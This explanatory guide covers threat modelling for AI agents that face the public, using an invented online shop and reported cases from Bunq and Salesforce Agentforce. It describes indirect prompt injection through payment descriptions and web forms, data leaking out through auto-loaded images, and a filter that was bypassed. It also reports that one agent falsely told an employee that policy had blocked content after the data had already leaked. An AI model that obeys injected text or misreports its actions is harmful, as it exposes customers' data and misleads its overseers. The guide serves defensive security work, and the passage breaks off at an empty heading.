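# Threat modelling for AI agents that face the public: from the threats to guardrails, monitoring and user notices

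## What an externally exposed agent is and what its threat model is for

Threat modelling means working out, preferably before a system goes into use, what could go wrong with it, who or what could cause the harm, and what the people running it will do about it, then recording the results in a threat model. Software engineers have made threat models for decades, mostly for programs that behave the same way each time they run. The method needs some changes to fit AI agents, a different kind of system that companies now put in front of their customers.

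An agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and calls tools to reach a goal. A program that reads a complaint about a lost parcel, looks up the parcel and books a second delivery is an agent, but one that only drafts a reply is not. A tool is any software the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a function that takes an order number and returns the delivery date.

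An externally exposed agent takes input from people outside the organisation that runs it. An airline's public chat assistant is the obvious example. An agent that sorts a company's incoming mail also counts, even if no customer knows it exists, because anyone can write to the address.

Such an agent often involves two organisations. The deployer puts it into use under its own authority, and the provider develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Dina (2026) reported in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* that the US insurer Guardian Life will use agents from the software company Sierra for about a million dental-benefit calls a year, which makes Guardian the deployer and Sierra the provider. A company that builds an agent for its own website under its own name is both deployer and provider. The deployer has to do the threat modelling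 even when it buys the agent ready-made, since only the deployer knows which records it will connect to the agent and what it has promised its customers.

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, as when a customer tells a support agent that its refund rules no longer apply and the agent acts on this. It is indirect if the text is in other content the agent reads. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A guardrail is a check or limit that stops a bad result before it takes effect, such as a filter that holds back a reply containing another customer's address.

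### When strangers can talk to it

An internal assistant's users are identifiable staff, bound by contracts, who could face consequences for misusing it, but anyone can use a public agent. A stranger need not give a real name and can reword a failed attempt and try again with a few minutes' typing.

Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti, gave some idea of the effort an attack takes at DEF CON 34, a large hacker conference. Heaton's *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf* (2026) reports that De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends on customer-service chatbots, used no automated scanner, and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report security flaws. An ordinary customer would not do as well as a professional like De Ceukelaire, but a few weekends is little time for an attacker who hopes to make money. The stranger using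 a public-facing agent can also be another AI agent. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* covers banks that have detected customers' personal AI agents working inside the customers' accounts. Deployers may therefore be wrong to assume that visitors have human patience and typing speed.

The stranger's attempts are worrying because the agent has access that the stranger lacks. A customer cannot query a shop's order database, but can ask an agent that can. Security engineers call this failure a confused deputy, where someone with few rights gets a trusted system with many rights to do what that person could not do directly. The logs then record an action by a legitimate account, which, as the agencies point out, can delay detection.

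The agent also acts in the company's name. Its emails come from the company's address and its answers appear under the company's logo, so recipients have good reason to believe what it says, even when it is wrong.

### Why the ordinary method needs adapting

Microsoft, in guidance from its security team, names three characteristics of AI systems that upset conventional threat modelling.

The first item on its list is nondeterminism. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so threat modellers have to consider a range of likely behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes, rather than trace a single path through the code. If an agent refuses an improper refund in a test, that is some evidence that it will refuse the next one, but not a guarantee. Models also perform differently across languages, dialects and cultural contexts, so a deployer who tests only in English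 may learn little about how the agent will respond to customers who write in other languages.

Microsoft calls the next characteristic instruction-following bias. A language model receives the company's rules and the customer's message in one stream of text, and its developers have trained it to be helpful and compliant. Prompt injection works because the model cannot reliably tell which parts of that text carry authority. Conventional software treats what a stranger types as data, so in a properly written program, nothing entered in the name field of an order form can change the refund rules.

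The remaining characteristic is reach through tools and memory. An agent can call other software, store information and start further processes without waiting for a person, so a mistake in one step carries into the next. A false statement that the agent saves to memory in one conversation may influence a later one.

These characteristics cause most of their harm in combination. The support agents now on sale can issue refunds, and customers can persuade them to do it. An old automated phone line could issue a refund, but no caller could talk it into one, and customers could talk an early chatbot into almost anything except a refund, which it had no way to issue.

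Microsoft asks teams to model accidents as well as attacks. For example, users may mistake an answer for expert judgement, or rely on a wrong answer because the design makes the error hard to spot. A conventional threat model easily leaves out such accidents because it focuses on intruders and thieves.

Microsoft overstates the contrast in places. It describes traditional threat modelling as assuming that teams can mitigate risks completely, yet security teams accepted leftover risk long before language models arrived. The Australian centre and its partners instead emphasise that AI systems are IT systems, and argue that organisations should secure them within the frameworks they already have. The two positions are compatible, because a deployer can keep the method and change some of its assumptions, chiefly the assumption that the central component will follow its instructions.

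### The agencies' advice and what companies launch

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries released joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The agencies were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The agencies tell organisations to model threats while planning a deployment, using up-to-date catalogues of attacks on agentic AI systems, and to keep monitoring the agent once it is running.

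The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive tasks, they suggest considering other solutions first, since dropping a low-value process altogether may carry less risk than handing it to an agent. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk before efficiency. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified on 10 September, states the low-risk limit in the same words.

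Companies have departed from this guidance. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers three capabilities that Amazon Web Services (AWS) added to its customer-service product on 30 November, seven months after the guidance. According to Wheatley's *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (2026), one of them verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates the return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the sum exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgement. Guardian's agents will handle payments and claim checks as well as the dental calls, and dental benefits are hard to call "non-sensitive". In a milder use, shoppers at YSL Beauty and Kiehl's track orders and get answers through the service described in PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time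 64% With AI* (2026), though even order tracking requires reading a customer's record.

Companies already spend substantial sums on AI for customer service. Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents, has passed $400 million in revenue (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2025, the research firm Gartner surveyed 321 customer-service leaders, and 91% reported pressure from their executives to implement AI (Gartner, 2026). Gartner's survey of 199 such leaders in April and May 2026 found that spending on AI had risen by 38%, while overall service budgets had grown by 2% (Gartner, 2026).

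On refunds, the practice may be closer to the advice than it looks. The agencies want the people who design or operate a system to decide when it needs human approval, and setting a refund limit in advance is one way to do that. The other AWS trigger, a need for human judgement, is harder to reconcile with the advice if the agent itself decides when that need arises. Commercial incentives can also discourage escalation. Wheatley reports that the same release includes tools to identify agents that force too many handoffs to humans, but a handoff that looks like underperformance may have been the agent's safest choice.

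The gap is real for sensitive data. The agencies give no figure or list to define low risk, but they tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that test, a small refund might be low-risk, but access to every customer's order history and home address probably would not be, because a disclosure can't be undone. A deployer that connects those records anyway is departing from the advice of six government agencies, and should do so knowingly. A threat model is useful largely because writing one requires the deployer to state which tasks go beyond low risk, why the benefit justifies them, and what would keep the agent from causing harm.

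### A shop and its four threats

In this invented example, an online shop uses a support agent to answer customers on its website and by email. The agent handles 20,000 conversations a day. It can read order records, give refunds of up to $50 without approval, and email customers a transcript on request. This combination of abilities is ordinary, and four threats stand out.

| Threat | What happens | Who sets it off | Who suffers |
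|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | One customer's data reaches another | A prying user, or a mix-up with no ill intent | The customer whose data leaks |
| T2 | The agent pays an undeserved refund | A dishonest customer | The shop |
| T3 | The agent invents a policy | Nobody; there is no attacker | The customer who relies on it, then the shop |
| T4 | The agent's email deceives third parties | An outsider who exploits the shop's address | People who may never have bought anything there |

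Researchers at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, have demonstrated something close to T1. They built a replica of a customer-service agent used by the consultancy McKinsey and connected it to a test database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the replica disclosed complete customer records. No real customer lost anything, and Zenity has a commercial interest in the result, but the demonstration shows that an agent with this design and access can leak whole records to someone with no right to them.

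T2 needs no technical skill. People lied to human support staff about parcels long before agents existed. The $50 cap limits the loss from any one lie, but not the total loss. If one conversation in a hundred ended in an undeserved refund of the full $50, the shop would make 200 such refunds and lose $10,000 every day.

T3 arises from how developers train language models. The agencies explain that training typically rewards answers that resemble ones people rated highly, and does less to make a model recognise when a question falls outside its knowledge. If a customer asks about a return period that the shop's help pages do not mention, the agent may invent a plausible one. Giving the agent the right documents reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because the agent may still draw on its training without indicating this. If this happened in one conversation in 10,000, two customers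 a day would receive a promise the shop never made. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for such invented answers.

T4 is the threat a shop is most likely to overlook, because the transcript feature looks harmless. It was the clearest of De Ceukelaire's findings. Some chatbots did not properly check who was asking for a transcript, and according to Heaton, this let an attacker send someone else a phishing message from the company's trusted address. The attack would work even if the shop's customer database were secure.

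The shop might keep its defences in order by linking every guardrail, staff alert and user notice to a named threat, and by making sure every threat has a response. That response can be a decision to accept the remaining risk, provided that someone makes the decision and records it in the threat register, a table with one row per threat.

Few would dispute that each threat needs a response. Microsoft asks teams for an explicit response plan for every threat they identify, however unlikely, and its *Complete AI threat modeling* lists pairing risks with clear mitigations, instead of merely documenting them, as a measure of success. Whether every guardrail must be tied to a specific threat is more debatable. Microsoft lists slower responses, added complexity and staff time for logging and review as drawbacks of controls, and a control that addresses no identified threat has these drawbacks without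 a benefit anyone can state. However, the agencies recommend several overlapping layers of defence and warn that agents may behave in ways their developers did not foresee. A general control, such as a limit on how many actions the agent may take in an hour, can catch a threat that nobody thought to write down. A shop that removed every defence not matched to a threat in its table would be relying heavily on its ability to foresee threats.

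## Mapping what the agent can read, do and reach

A team can't say what might go wrong with an agent until it knows what the agent reads, what it can do and where its output goes. Finding this out takes a good share of the time spent on threat modelling. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends at least two hours for a threat modelling meeting, and the first hour usually goes on understanding the system's architecture and choosing which uses to examine. Someone should bring a draft diagram of the system to the meeting.

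### Listing the assets

The map starts with assets, the things worth protecting. These include money and passwords, but also less obvious assets such as customer trust and privacy. For AI systems, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds user safety, the integrity of the instructions the model receives, and the integrity of the agent's actions. Microsoft's security team finds that companies often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures there cause the most lasting damage.

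The shop's list might have five entries: customers' order records, the money the agent can refund, the accuracy of its promises, the reputation of the shop's email address, and customers' physical safety. Safety is on the list because an order record contains a home address, which a customer's violent former partner could ask for. Customers may also ask the agent whether a damaged kettle is safe to use.

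Microsoft advises teams to start with assets rather than attacks, and the paper *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) argues for the same order. It contrasts frameworks that analyse individual attacks on particular products with a method that starts from the assets and traces how both ordinary software flaws and AI-specific ones could affect each asset. An older procedure from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, covers entry points before assets. The shop's T3, the invented policy, supports putting assets first, because a team that began by collecting attacks could miss it. A team that had already listed "the truth of what the agent promises" as an asset would have to ask what could damage it.

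Listing assets also raises the question of what the agent must never do. The shop might decide that its agent must never give a customer's address to anyone else, whatever reason the person offers.

### Drawing the diagram

A data flow diagram is a simplified picture of how data moves between the parts of a system. In the version on Salesforce's training site, ovals represent processes that act on data and cylinders represent places that store it. Arrows connect them, and Microsoft recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it. Dashed red lines often mark trust boundaries, where data or requests must be checked before they are trusted.

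The easiest way to draw the diagram for an agent is to follow one conversation. A customer types a question about a late parcel into the shop's chat window. The shop's server builds the prompt, which is the full text that the model will read. It contains the shop's rules, the conversation so far, the customer's order record and perhaps a help page. The model returns either a reply or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the server runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. When the model returns a reply, the server sends it to the customer's browser and saves the conversation. An email follows a similar path, but the reply ends up in an inbox that the shop does not control.

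The team then marks every entry point, tool, memory store and outbound channel on the drawing. Microsoft also recommends marking the points where a person must approve a step, which for the shop means any refund above $50. Some entry points are easy to miss. Microsoft's February 2026 list includes plugins, memory and model updates alongside prompts and retrieved data. A model update counts because the provider can change how the agent responds to the same text without the shop changing anything. OWASP also lists exit points, which matter for threats like T1, where the harm occurs when data leaves.

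*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) released in June, applies the same idea to the agent's whole workflow. System owners trace each workflow to find where an attacker could exploit a weakness. The agency's examples include automated client onboarding and fraud detection.

The diagram has to describe the system as it runs. To check this, the team can run a few dozen test conversations, print the full text that reached the model each time, and work out where every passage came from. A passage that matches no arrow means the diagram is missing an entry point. A shop that bought its agent may be unable to see this text, in which case it should ask the provider which fields go into the prompt, what the agent remembers and for how long, and whether the chat window loads images. Until the provider answers, the team should mark those parts of the diagram "unknown"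 and treat them as untrusted.

### Why the prompt is a boundary

Conventional diagrams show trust boundaries where data passes between zones, for example from the public internet to a private network. An agent also has a trust boundary inside the shop's own server, at the step that assembles the prompt.

Before assembly, ordinary software can still trace the refund rules to the shop, the question to a stranger, and the delivery note to whoever placed the order. Afterwards they form one undivided text, so any check that depends on a passage's origin has to happen before or during assembly. Microsoft calls the assembly process "a first-class security boundary" and treats any place where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk.

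The origin of a text can also get lost when the agent stores and reuses it. Suppose a customer writes that she thinks someone on the phone promised her a refund. The agent summarises the conversation as "customer promised refund" and saves the summary. The next day, the server puts it into a new prompt as one of the shop's own case notes. Nobody has attacked the system, but a customer's uncertain memory now looks like a commitment in the shop's files. For each memory store, the map should record whose words can end up in it as well as who can read it.

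### The shop's inputs, tools and exits

The team asks who can write to each input. Suppose the shop's orders include a gift message and a delivery note, and the agent keeps summaries of past conversations.

| What goes into the prompt | Who can write to it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's rules | Staff who maintain the agent | Trusted, if the shop controls who can edit them |
| Chat messages and emails | Anyone | Untrusted |
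| Prices, order dates and delivery status | The shop's and the courier's systems | Trusted as facts about the order |
| Names, gift messages and delivery notes | Whoever placed the order | Untrusted, even though the shop stores them |
| Help pages | Staff, and customers if the pages take comments | Trusted only where staff alone can write |
| Summaries of past conversations | The agent, using customers' words | Untrusted |

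The agent has three tools, and the map should show whose authority each one uses. The order lookup runs under a service account, a login for software rather than a person. This account can read every order in the shop, not just those of the customer asking, which makes T1 possible. The refund tool uses the shop's money to refund the card that paid for the order. The transcript tool sends mail from the shop's address. The team has to record these powers before it can narrow them with permission limits.

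Data can leave by more routes than the reply the customer reads.

| Route out | Who can receive the data | Does anyone have to click? |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the chat window | Whoever is using the chat | No |
| Emailed reply or transcript | Whoever can read that inbox | No |
| Link in a reply | The site at the other end | Not always, since some programs fetch links to show a preview |
| Image in a reply | The server that hosts the image | No, if the browser or mail program loads images automatically |
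| Refund | The payment company | No |
| Saved conversations and logs | Staff, and the provider if it hosts them | No |

Links and images need their own rows because they may point to a server that belongs to a stranger. When a program loads an image, it sends a request to the image's host, and that request can carry information out of the conversation while the customer sees only a picture or nothing at all. Guardrails can filter links and images, but only if the team knows which channels display them. The shop's chat window and its emails may handle them differently, and the shop doesn't control the customer's mail program.

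### Proving who is asking

The map also needs to record how users prove who they are on each channel. On the shop's website, some customers log in with a password, while guests may have only an order number. The sender's address on an email is only a claim about who sent it, so it needs checking. If the shop added a phone line, that would need its own entry. The weakest of these checks limits how safe an account is, because a strong password does little for a customer if anyone with an order number can get the same information by email.

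*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that some of the agents whose flaws earned De Ceukelaire bounties acted for people whose identity no system had properly verified. Software outside the model must therefore verify identity. The model can ask a customer for a code, but it should not decide whether the code is right, because a customer might persuade it to accept a wrong one.

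In a sound design, the login system verifies the customer and passes the account number directly to the order tool. The model can request "this customer's orders" but cannot choose which customer that is. On the diagram, the arrow that carries the account number to the order database should start at the login system. If it starts at the model, the shop is relying on the model to identify the customer correctly.

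Stricter checks will annoy some customers, particularly guests who have lost their order number. The shop can limit this by recording which tools need proof of identity. Customers would then have to prove who they are when they request an address or a transcript, but not when they ask about the returns policy.

Proof of identity will not stop every threat. Microsoft tells teams to question the assumption that all authenticated users have benign intent. The dishonest customer in T2 may well log in with their own password and ask for a refund on an order they really placed.

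### A two-cent payment at Bunq

Bunq is a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, and its app includes an AI assistant. When a customer asks about recent spending, the assistant fetches the customer's transactions, including the description that each payment's sender wrote. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report that their security firm, Blue41, influenced the assistant's answer in a test through the description field of a €0.02 transfer it had made.

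The assistant had treated that field as the bank's own data, although anyone who could send a payment could write in it. The test showed that customers could be phished inside the bank's own app. In the demonstration, the assistant presented a false request to log in again as a genuine message from the bank, and such a message could refer to the customer's real transactions. The assistant could do this without being able to move money.

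Bunq's existing guardrails missed the text because, on its own, it looked like an ordinary payment description. Blue41 discussed several remedies with the bank, including keeping unneeded transaction fields out of the prompt, separating data from instructions, restricting links in replies and monitoring for unusual answers. The two companies then confirmed that the measures Bunq had adopted fixed the weakness. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that guardrails alone are not enough. That interest does not undermine its finding about the payment description field, and Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes a separate banking assistant in which the payment reference and an uploaded PDF were entry points.

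A diagram with one box marked "transaction database" would have hidden this problem. The bank's systems produce the amount and date of a payment, but a stranger can write the description stored next to them. The map therefore has to show individual fields, at least those that hold free text. Blue41 lists merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents and notes in customer records as other places to look. This detail can also reveal a simple fix. If a question about last month's spending needs only amounts and dates, the server can leave the descriptions out of the prompt.

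### A sales form at Salesforce

The other case concerns an agent built on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. On 24 September 2026, Zenity, the security firm that built the McKinsey replica, published a set of weaknesses in Agentforce under the name SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) traces them to Web-to-Lead, a standard feature that saves what visitors type into a public web form among the company's customer records. When an employee later asked the agent to process the new enquiry, the agent treated the visitor's text as instructions. A company could easily have classed this agent as internal, because only employees talked to it.

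The agent could read far more than sales enquiries. In Zenity's tests, company names, deal sizes and email addresses could leave the customer database without a click, through images that the employee's browser loaded automatically or link previews that the messaging service Slack generated. Salesforce had a filter that should have blocked links and images from unapproved sites, but Zenity found ways around it. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, adds that the agent could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already gone. The agent could also post in Slack without the employee's confirmation or a clear sign of who had started the message, so an outsider could use it to send phishing messages to staff.

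Zenity reported the problems to Salesforce on 1 June. According to the timeline in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), Zenity confirmed the link filter repair on 19 August, a day after the date Poireault gives. From 20 August, Slack posts showed who was behind them. By 21 September, sixteen weeks after the report, Zenity had confirmed the last fix, which requires the user's confirmation before the agent posts. There is no public evidence that anyone used the weaknesses in a real attack.

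三村 describes the agent as using its own permissions, whereas Antipov describes it as working within the employee's rights. A company mapping what such an agent can reach has to establish whose permissions it uses, because that determines how many records one malicious enquiry could expose.

An earlier Agentforce flaw, ForcedLeak, also exposed companies that had Web-to-Lead switched on. The security firm Noma reported it in July 2025, and it had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded further weaknesses in April 2026, again through public forms, in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The vendors patched these too, but no patch can close the entry point entirely, because a sales form exists to let strangers write to the company.

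Zenity argues that the same risk exists in any agent that reads records submitted by outsiders, displays links or images, and can query sensitive data. The shop's agent meets all three conditions. With a complete map, the team can see this by following the arrows from the delivery note to the model, then to the order database, and then to the customer's screen.

### Signs of a bad map

If the map matches the design document exactly, the team probably drew it from that document. Design documents describe what a team meant to build, often before someone added a transcript button or the provider switched on image previews. Microsoft reports that AI systems are more likely to fail in the gaps between components, where everyone assumes a control exists but nothing enforces it. Design documents rarely show those gaps. A team that learned nothing new while drawing the map should go back to the test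 conversations and look at what reached the model.

Missing channels are another sign. People tend to picture a support agent as a chat window, so the map may cover the website thoroughly but leave out email or voice. If the shop's map left out email, it would omit T4 and the shop's weakest identity check.

The mistake behind both the Bunq and Salesforce cases is to draw the company's own database as a single box marked "trusted". This mistake is harder to spot because the diagram looks tidy. The company owns the database, but customers, suppliers and strangers wrote much of the text in it. The shop should split the box by author, which puts the delivery date and the delivery note on opposite sides of a trust boundary, even though both are in the same order record.

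## Finding the threats

The team works through the map with a fixed set of questions and writes each answer as a sentence about one possible harm. A useful sentence includes the cause, the route on the map, the asset harmed and the missing check. An example is "Someone hides an instruction in a delivery note and the agent reveals another customer's order, because the order tool does not check whose order it is." "Prompt injection" on its own is too vague to test or guard against.

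Security engineers have several sets of questions to choose from, and each turns up threats that the others miss.

### Six questions at each boundary

STRIDE is a method from Microsoft named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The team asks whether each kind could occur at each trust boundary on the map.

| Category | What the team asks | An answer from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pass as another person or system? | A stranger emails the agent under a customer's name |
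| Tampering | Can someone change data they should not? | A customer's false claim enters the saved summary as a fact |
| Repudiation | Can someone deny an action because the records are poor? | The log shows that the service account paid a refund, but not who asked for it |
| Information disclosure | Can data reach the wrong person? | The order lookup returns someone else's address |
| Denial of service | Can someone make the system unusable or ruinously expensive? | One visitor sends huge messages all night |
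| Elevation of privilege | Can someone do more than their rights allow? | A customer talks the agent into a refund that the rules forbid |

STRIDE gives a team short lists of ordinary security flaws, each tied to a place on the diagram. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain that analysts also have a standard mapping to guide them, which links data stores to information disclosure, for example. They also cite an earlier evaluation in which Scandariato and colleagues found that STRIDE takes a fair amount of time and that analysts using it still overlook threats.

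Agents fit the mapping badly. The security firm Bishop Fox points out in *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, so the analyst cannot simply look up its category.

STRIDE also handles two of the shop's threats poorly. In T2, the customer is genuine and the agent has permission to give the refund, so nobody has exceeded their rights. None of the six categories clearly describes a plain lie. In T4, the shop itself sends the deceptive message, so the message doesn't need a forged address. The team may ask whether an outsider can forge the shop's email address, find that the mail domain is well protected, and miss the threat.

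### Working backwards from the deceptive email

To build an attack tree, the team writes a harm at the top and asks what would have to be true for it to happen. It then asks the same about each answer, until it reaches conditions that someone can check in the running system. If several conditions must all hold, blocking one is enough, but if any one of them would be sufficient, the team has to block them all.

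For T4, the top of the tree might be "a person who never contacted the shop receives a deceptive message from the shop's address". Three conditions must all hold: the email goes to someone the outsider chose, it contains the outsider's words, and the recipient believes it. Each condition has several possible causes.

| Condition | Alternatives, any one of which is enough | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
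| The email goes to someone the outsider chose | The transcript tool accepts any address typed into the chat; the agent answers an email with a false sender; a guest order contains another person's address | Proof that the requester controls the address |
| The email carries the outsider's words | The transcript reproduces the customer's messages; the greeting uses an unrestricted name field; the agent repeats a gift message | A limit on whose text an email may contain |
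| The recipient believes it | The genuine address raises no warning; the shop's logo surrounds the text; nothing marks the words as a customer's | A fixed layout that explains the email and labels quoted text |

The team then compares each alternative with the map. Suppose the shop finds that all three routes in the top row are open. Restricting transcripts to confirmed addresses would close the first route, but the agent would still answer emails with false senders. The shop has to close all three routes to break that condition. If it can't, it can try to break the second condition instead, for example by emailing a link that opens the transcript only after login, so the email contains no customer text.

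The team should also ask how often the same path could run. With 20,000 conversations a day, a few hundred transcripts sent to strangers might not stand out, so the register should also record that there is no limit on transcripts per visitor.

The tree also exposes a problem unrelated to phishing. A customer who mistypes their email address will send their order details to a stranger. This belongs under T1, and the team finds it by asking how an email could reach the wrong person for any reason.

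Attack trees take time, and each covers only the harm at its top. A team that thinks the transcript button is harmless will never draw this tree. The asset list is a good source of starting points, because the team can ask what the worst outcome would be for each asset. Teams can also score a tree's branches, which helps with ranking later.

### Following a threat through the layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes MAESTRO, a method designed for AI agents. It divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of users and other agents. The team looks for threats in each layer, then asks how a failure in one could spread to the next.

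Leath and Huang (2026) argue in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that STRIDE works well at a single component or boundary, but that agents also fail across components and over time. MAESTRO is strongest at finding these wider failures. They ran a scanner built on it over the code of a typical assistant with five tools, and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Four of the nine were places where data crossed a trust boundary unchecked. Each was rated medium and its fix was easy to postpone, but together they meant that nothing checked the data anywhere between the user and the database.

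This demonstration comes from the people who built the scanner and the framework, and it does not compare them with other methods. The scanner covers only the first three layers, because it reads code and cannot observe a running system.

A shop that buys its agent from a provider controls few of the layers, so it would mostly use MAESTRO to find questions for the provider, such as who can change the model and who can read the logs. The monitoring layer is worth checking even for a small team, because Huang lists leaks through logs and dashboards there, and the shop's logs will contain the customer details it is trying to protect. Other entries, such as fake ratings in agent marketplaces, don't apply to a support agent.

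Another drawback is the number of recommendations. Leath and Huang's scanner produced 204 for one moderately complex agent. The framework has also grown to ten layers in the Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June for open peer review. A company with several cooperating agents may need that much structure, but the shop probably doesn't.

### Starting from what the agent can do

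GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, starts with an agent's capabilities, the kinds of action it can take on its own. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that people without security training understand risks more easily in terms of actions. Capabilities also change less often than tools. Several search tools may give an agent the same capability, and a single tool may give it many.

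The team considers three ways each capability could fail. The agent may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or other resource may malfunction. The team then names the harm each failure could cause. It repeats these steps for the agent's components, such as its memory, and for the design of the whole system.

GovTech Singapore publishes a list of risks for each capability, and all four of the shop's threats have a counterpart in it.

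| Capability | Risk in GovTech's list | The shop's threat |
|---|---|---|
| File and data management | Exposing personal or sensitive data | T1 |
| Business transactions | Allowing unauthorised transactions | T2 |
| Official communications | Making inaccurate promises or statements to the public | T3 |
| Official communications | Sending malicious content to recipients | T4 |

The list also suggests a threat the shop had not considered, that recipients may not realise an AI system wrote the email.

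GovTech's entries are broad. For example, "Allowing unauthorised transactions" doesn't specify whose words reach the refund tool, so the team still needs the map to turn the entry into a threat. The list can also get long: in Khoo and colleagues' worked example, an imaginary research agent with only three capabilities had 38 applicable risks before they narrowed the list. They suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This shortens the list but could remove a threat peculiar to one business, which no researcher has had a reason to study. Khoo and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

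A team the size of the shop's could sensibly start with the capability list, then apply STRIDE at the boundaries around each tool, and finally draw trees for the two or three worst harms.

### Using catalogues as prompts

Security organisations also publish catalogues of known threats to AI systems. A team should make its own list of threats before using one, because a catalogue's headings are general and won't cover specifics such as the team's own refund tool. For each catalogue entry, the team can then look for places on the map where the threat could occur, and record either a threat or a short reason for setting the entry aside.

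*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) is the list that fits the shop most closely, and it links most of its entries to a real incident or demonstrated attack. Five entries matter most for an agent that faces the public.

| Entry | What it covers | Where the shop should look |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text that redirects the agent to an attacker's aim | Chat, email, delivery notes |
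| Tool misuse and exploitation | Harmful use of a tool the agent may legitimately call | Refunds and transcripts |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An agent with more authority than the person it serves | The service account that reads every order |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information that affects later conversations | Saved summaries |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People persuaded by a confident agent | Customers, and staff who approve large refunds |

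The shop can set aside unexpected code execution, since its agent does not write or run programs. Cascading failures and insecure communication between agents mainly concern systems with several linked agents, and the shop has only one. A customer's personal AI agent may contact the shop, but the shop can treat that agent's messages like any other untrusted text. Rogue agents, which depart from their purpose and act on their own, are a lower priority while the shop's agent has only three narrow tools. Limits on those tools are also the main defence against this threat.

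The remaining entry, supply chain vulnerabilities, belongs in the questions for the provider, who chooses the model and its components. These decisions apply only to the current design. If the shop lets a courier's agent book returns directly with the shop's agent, it has to reconsider the entries about linked agents.

OWASP also updated its list for language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency head the list, followed by weaknesses in the supply chain, poisoned data or models, and unbounded consumption. The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, flaws in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of the model's output. Much of this overlaps with the agentic list, but some entries add something for the shop:

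- Excessive agency means that an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The shop's all-seeing service account is an example.
- Unbounded consumption covers runaway use of the model, which can cut off service or run up a large bill.
- Hidden context exposure concerns the instructions behind the agent. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* relays OWASP's advice to assume that outsiders can discover them, so the shop should keep passwords out of the prompt.
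- Improper output handling is last on the list, but the shop's replies can contain links and images, so it should not be last for the shop.

Data and model poisoning is less urgent for a shop that does not train models, as long as its threat model covers false entries in the agent's memory elsewhere. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the indexes that many agents use to search documents. These weaknesses matter if customers can write to the indexed pages, or if the provider keeps several companies' documents in one index.

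The ranking is a poor guide to any one company's priorities. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, and the Bunq and Salesforce cases show that the weakness is real, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat.

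MITRE ATLAS, a US nonprofit's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, is organised differently, by tactics and techniques. Tactics are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or extracting data, and techniques are ways to achieve them. This makes ATLAS most useful for filling in an attack tree. When the team can't think how an outsider would get from one condition to the next, it can look up the relevant tactic. OWASP has mapped its 2026 entries to ATLAS, so a team can start from a general OWASP entry and find specific ATLAS techniques. Someone without security training will find ATLAS harder to use than either OWASP list.

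### Three techniques on one company's system

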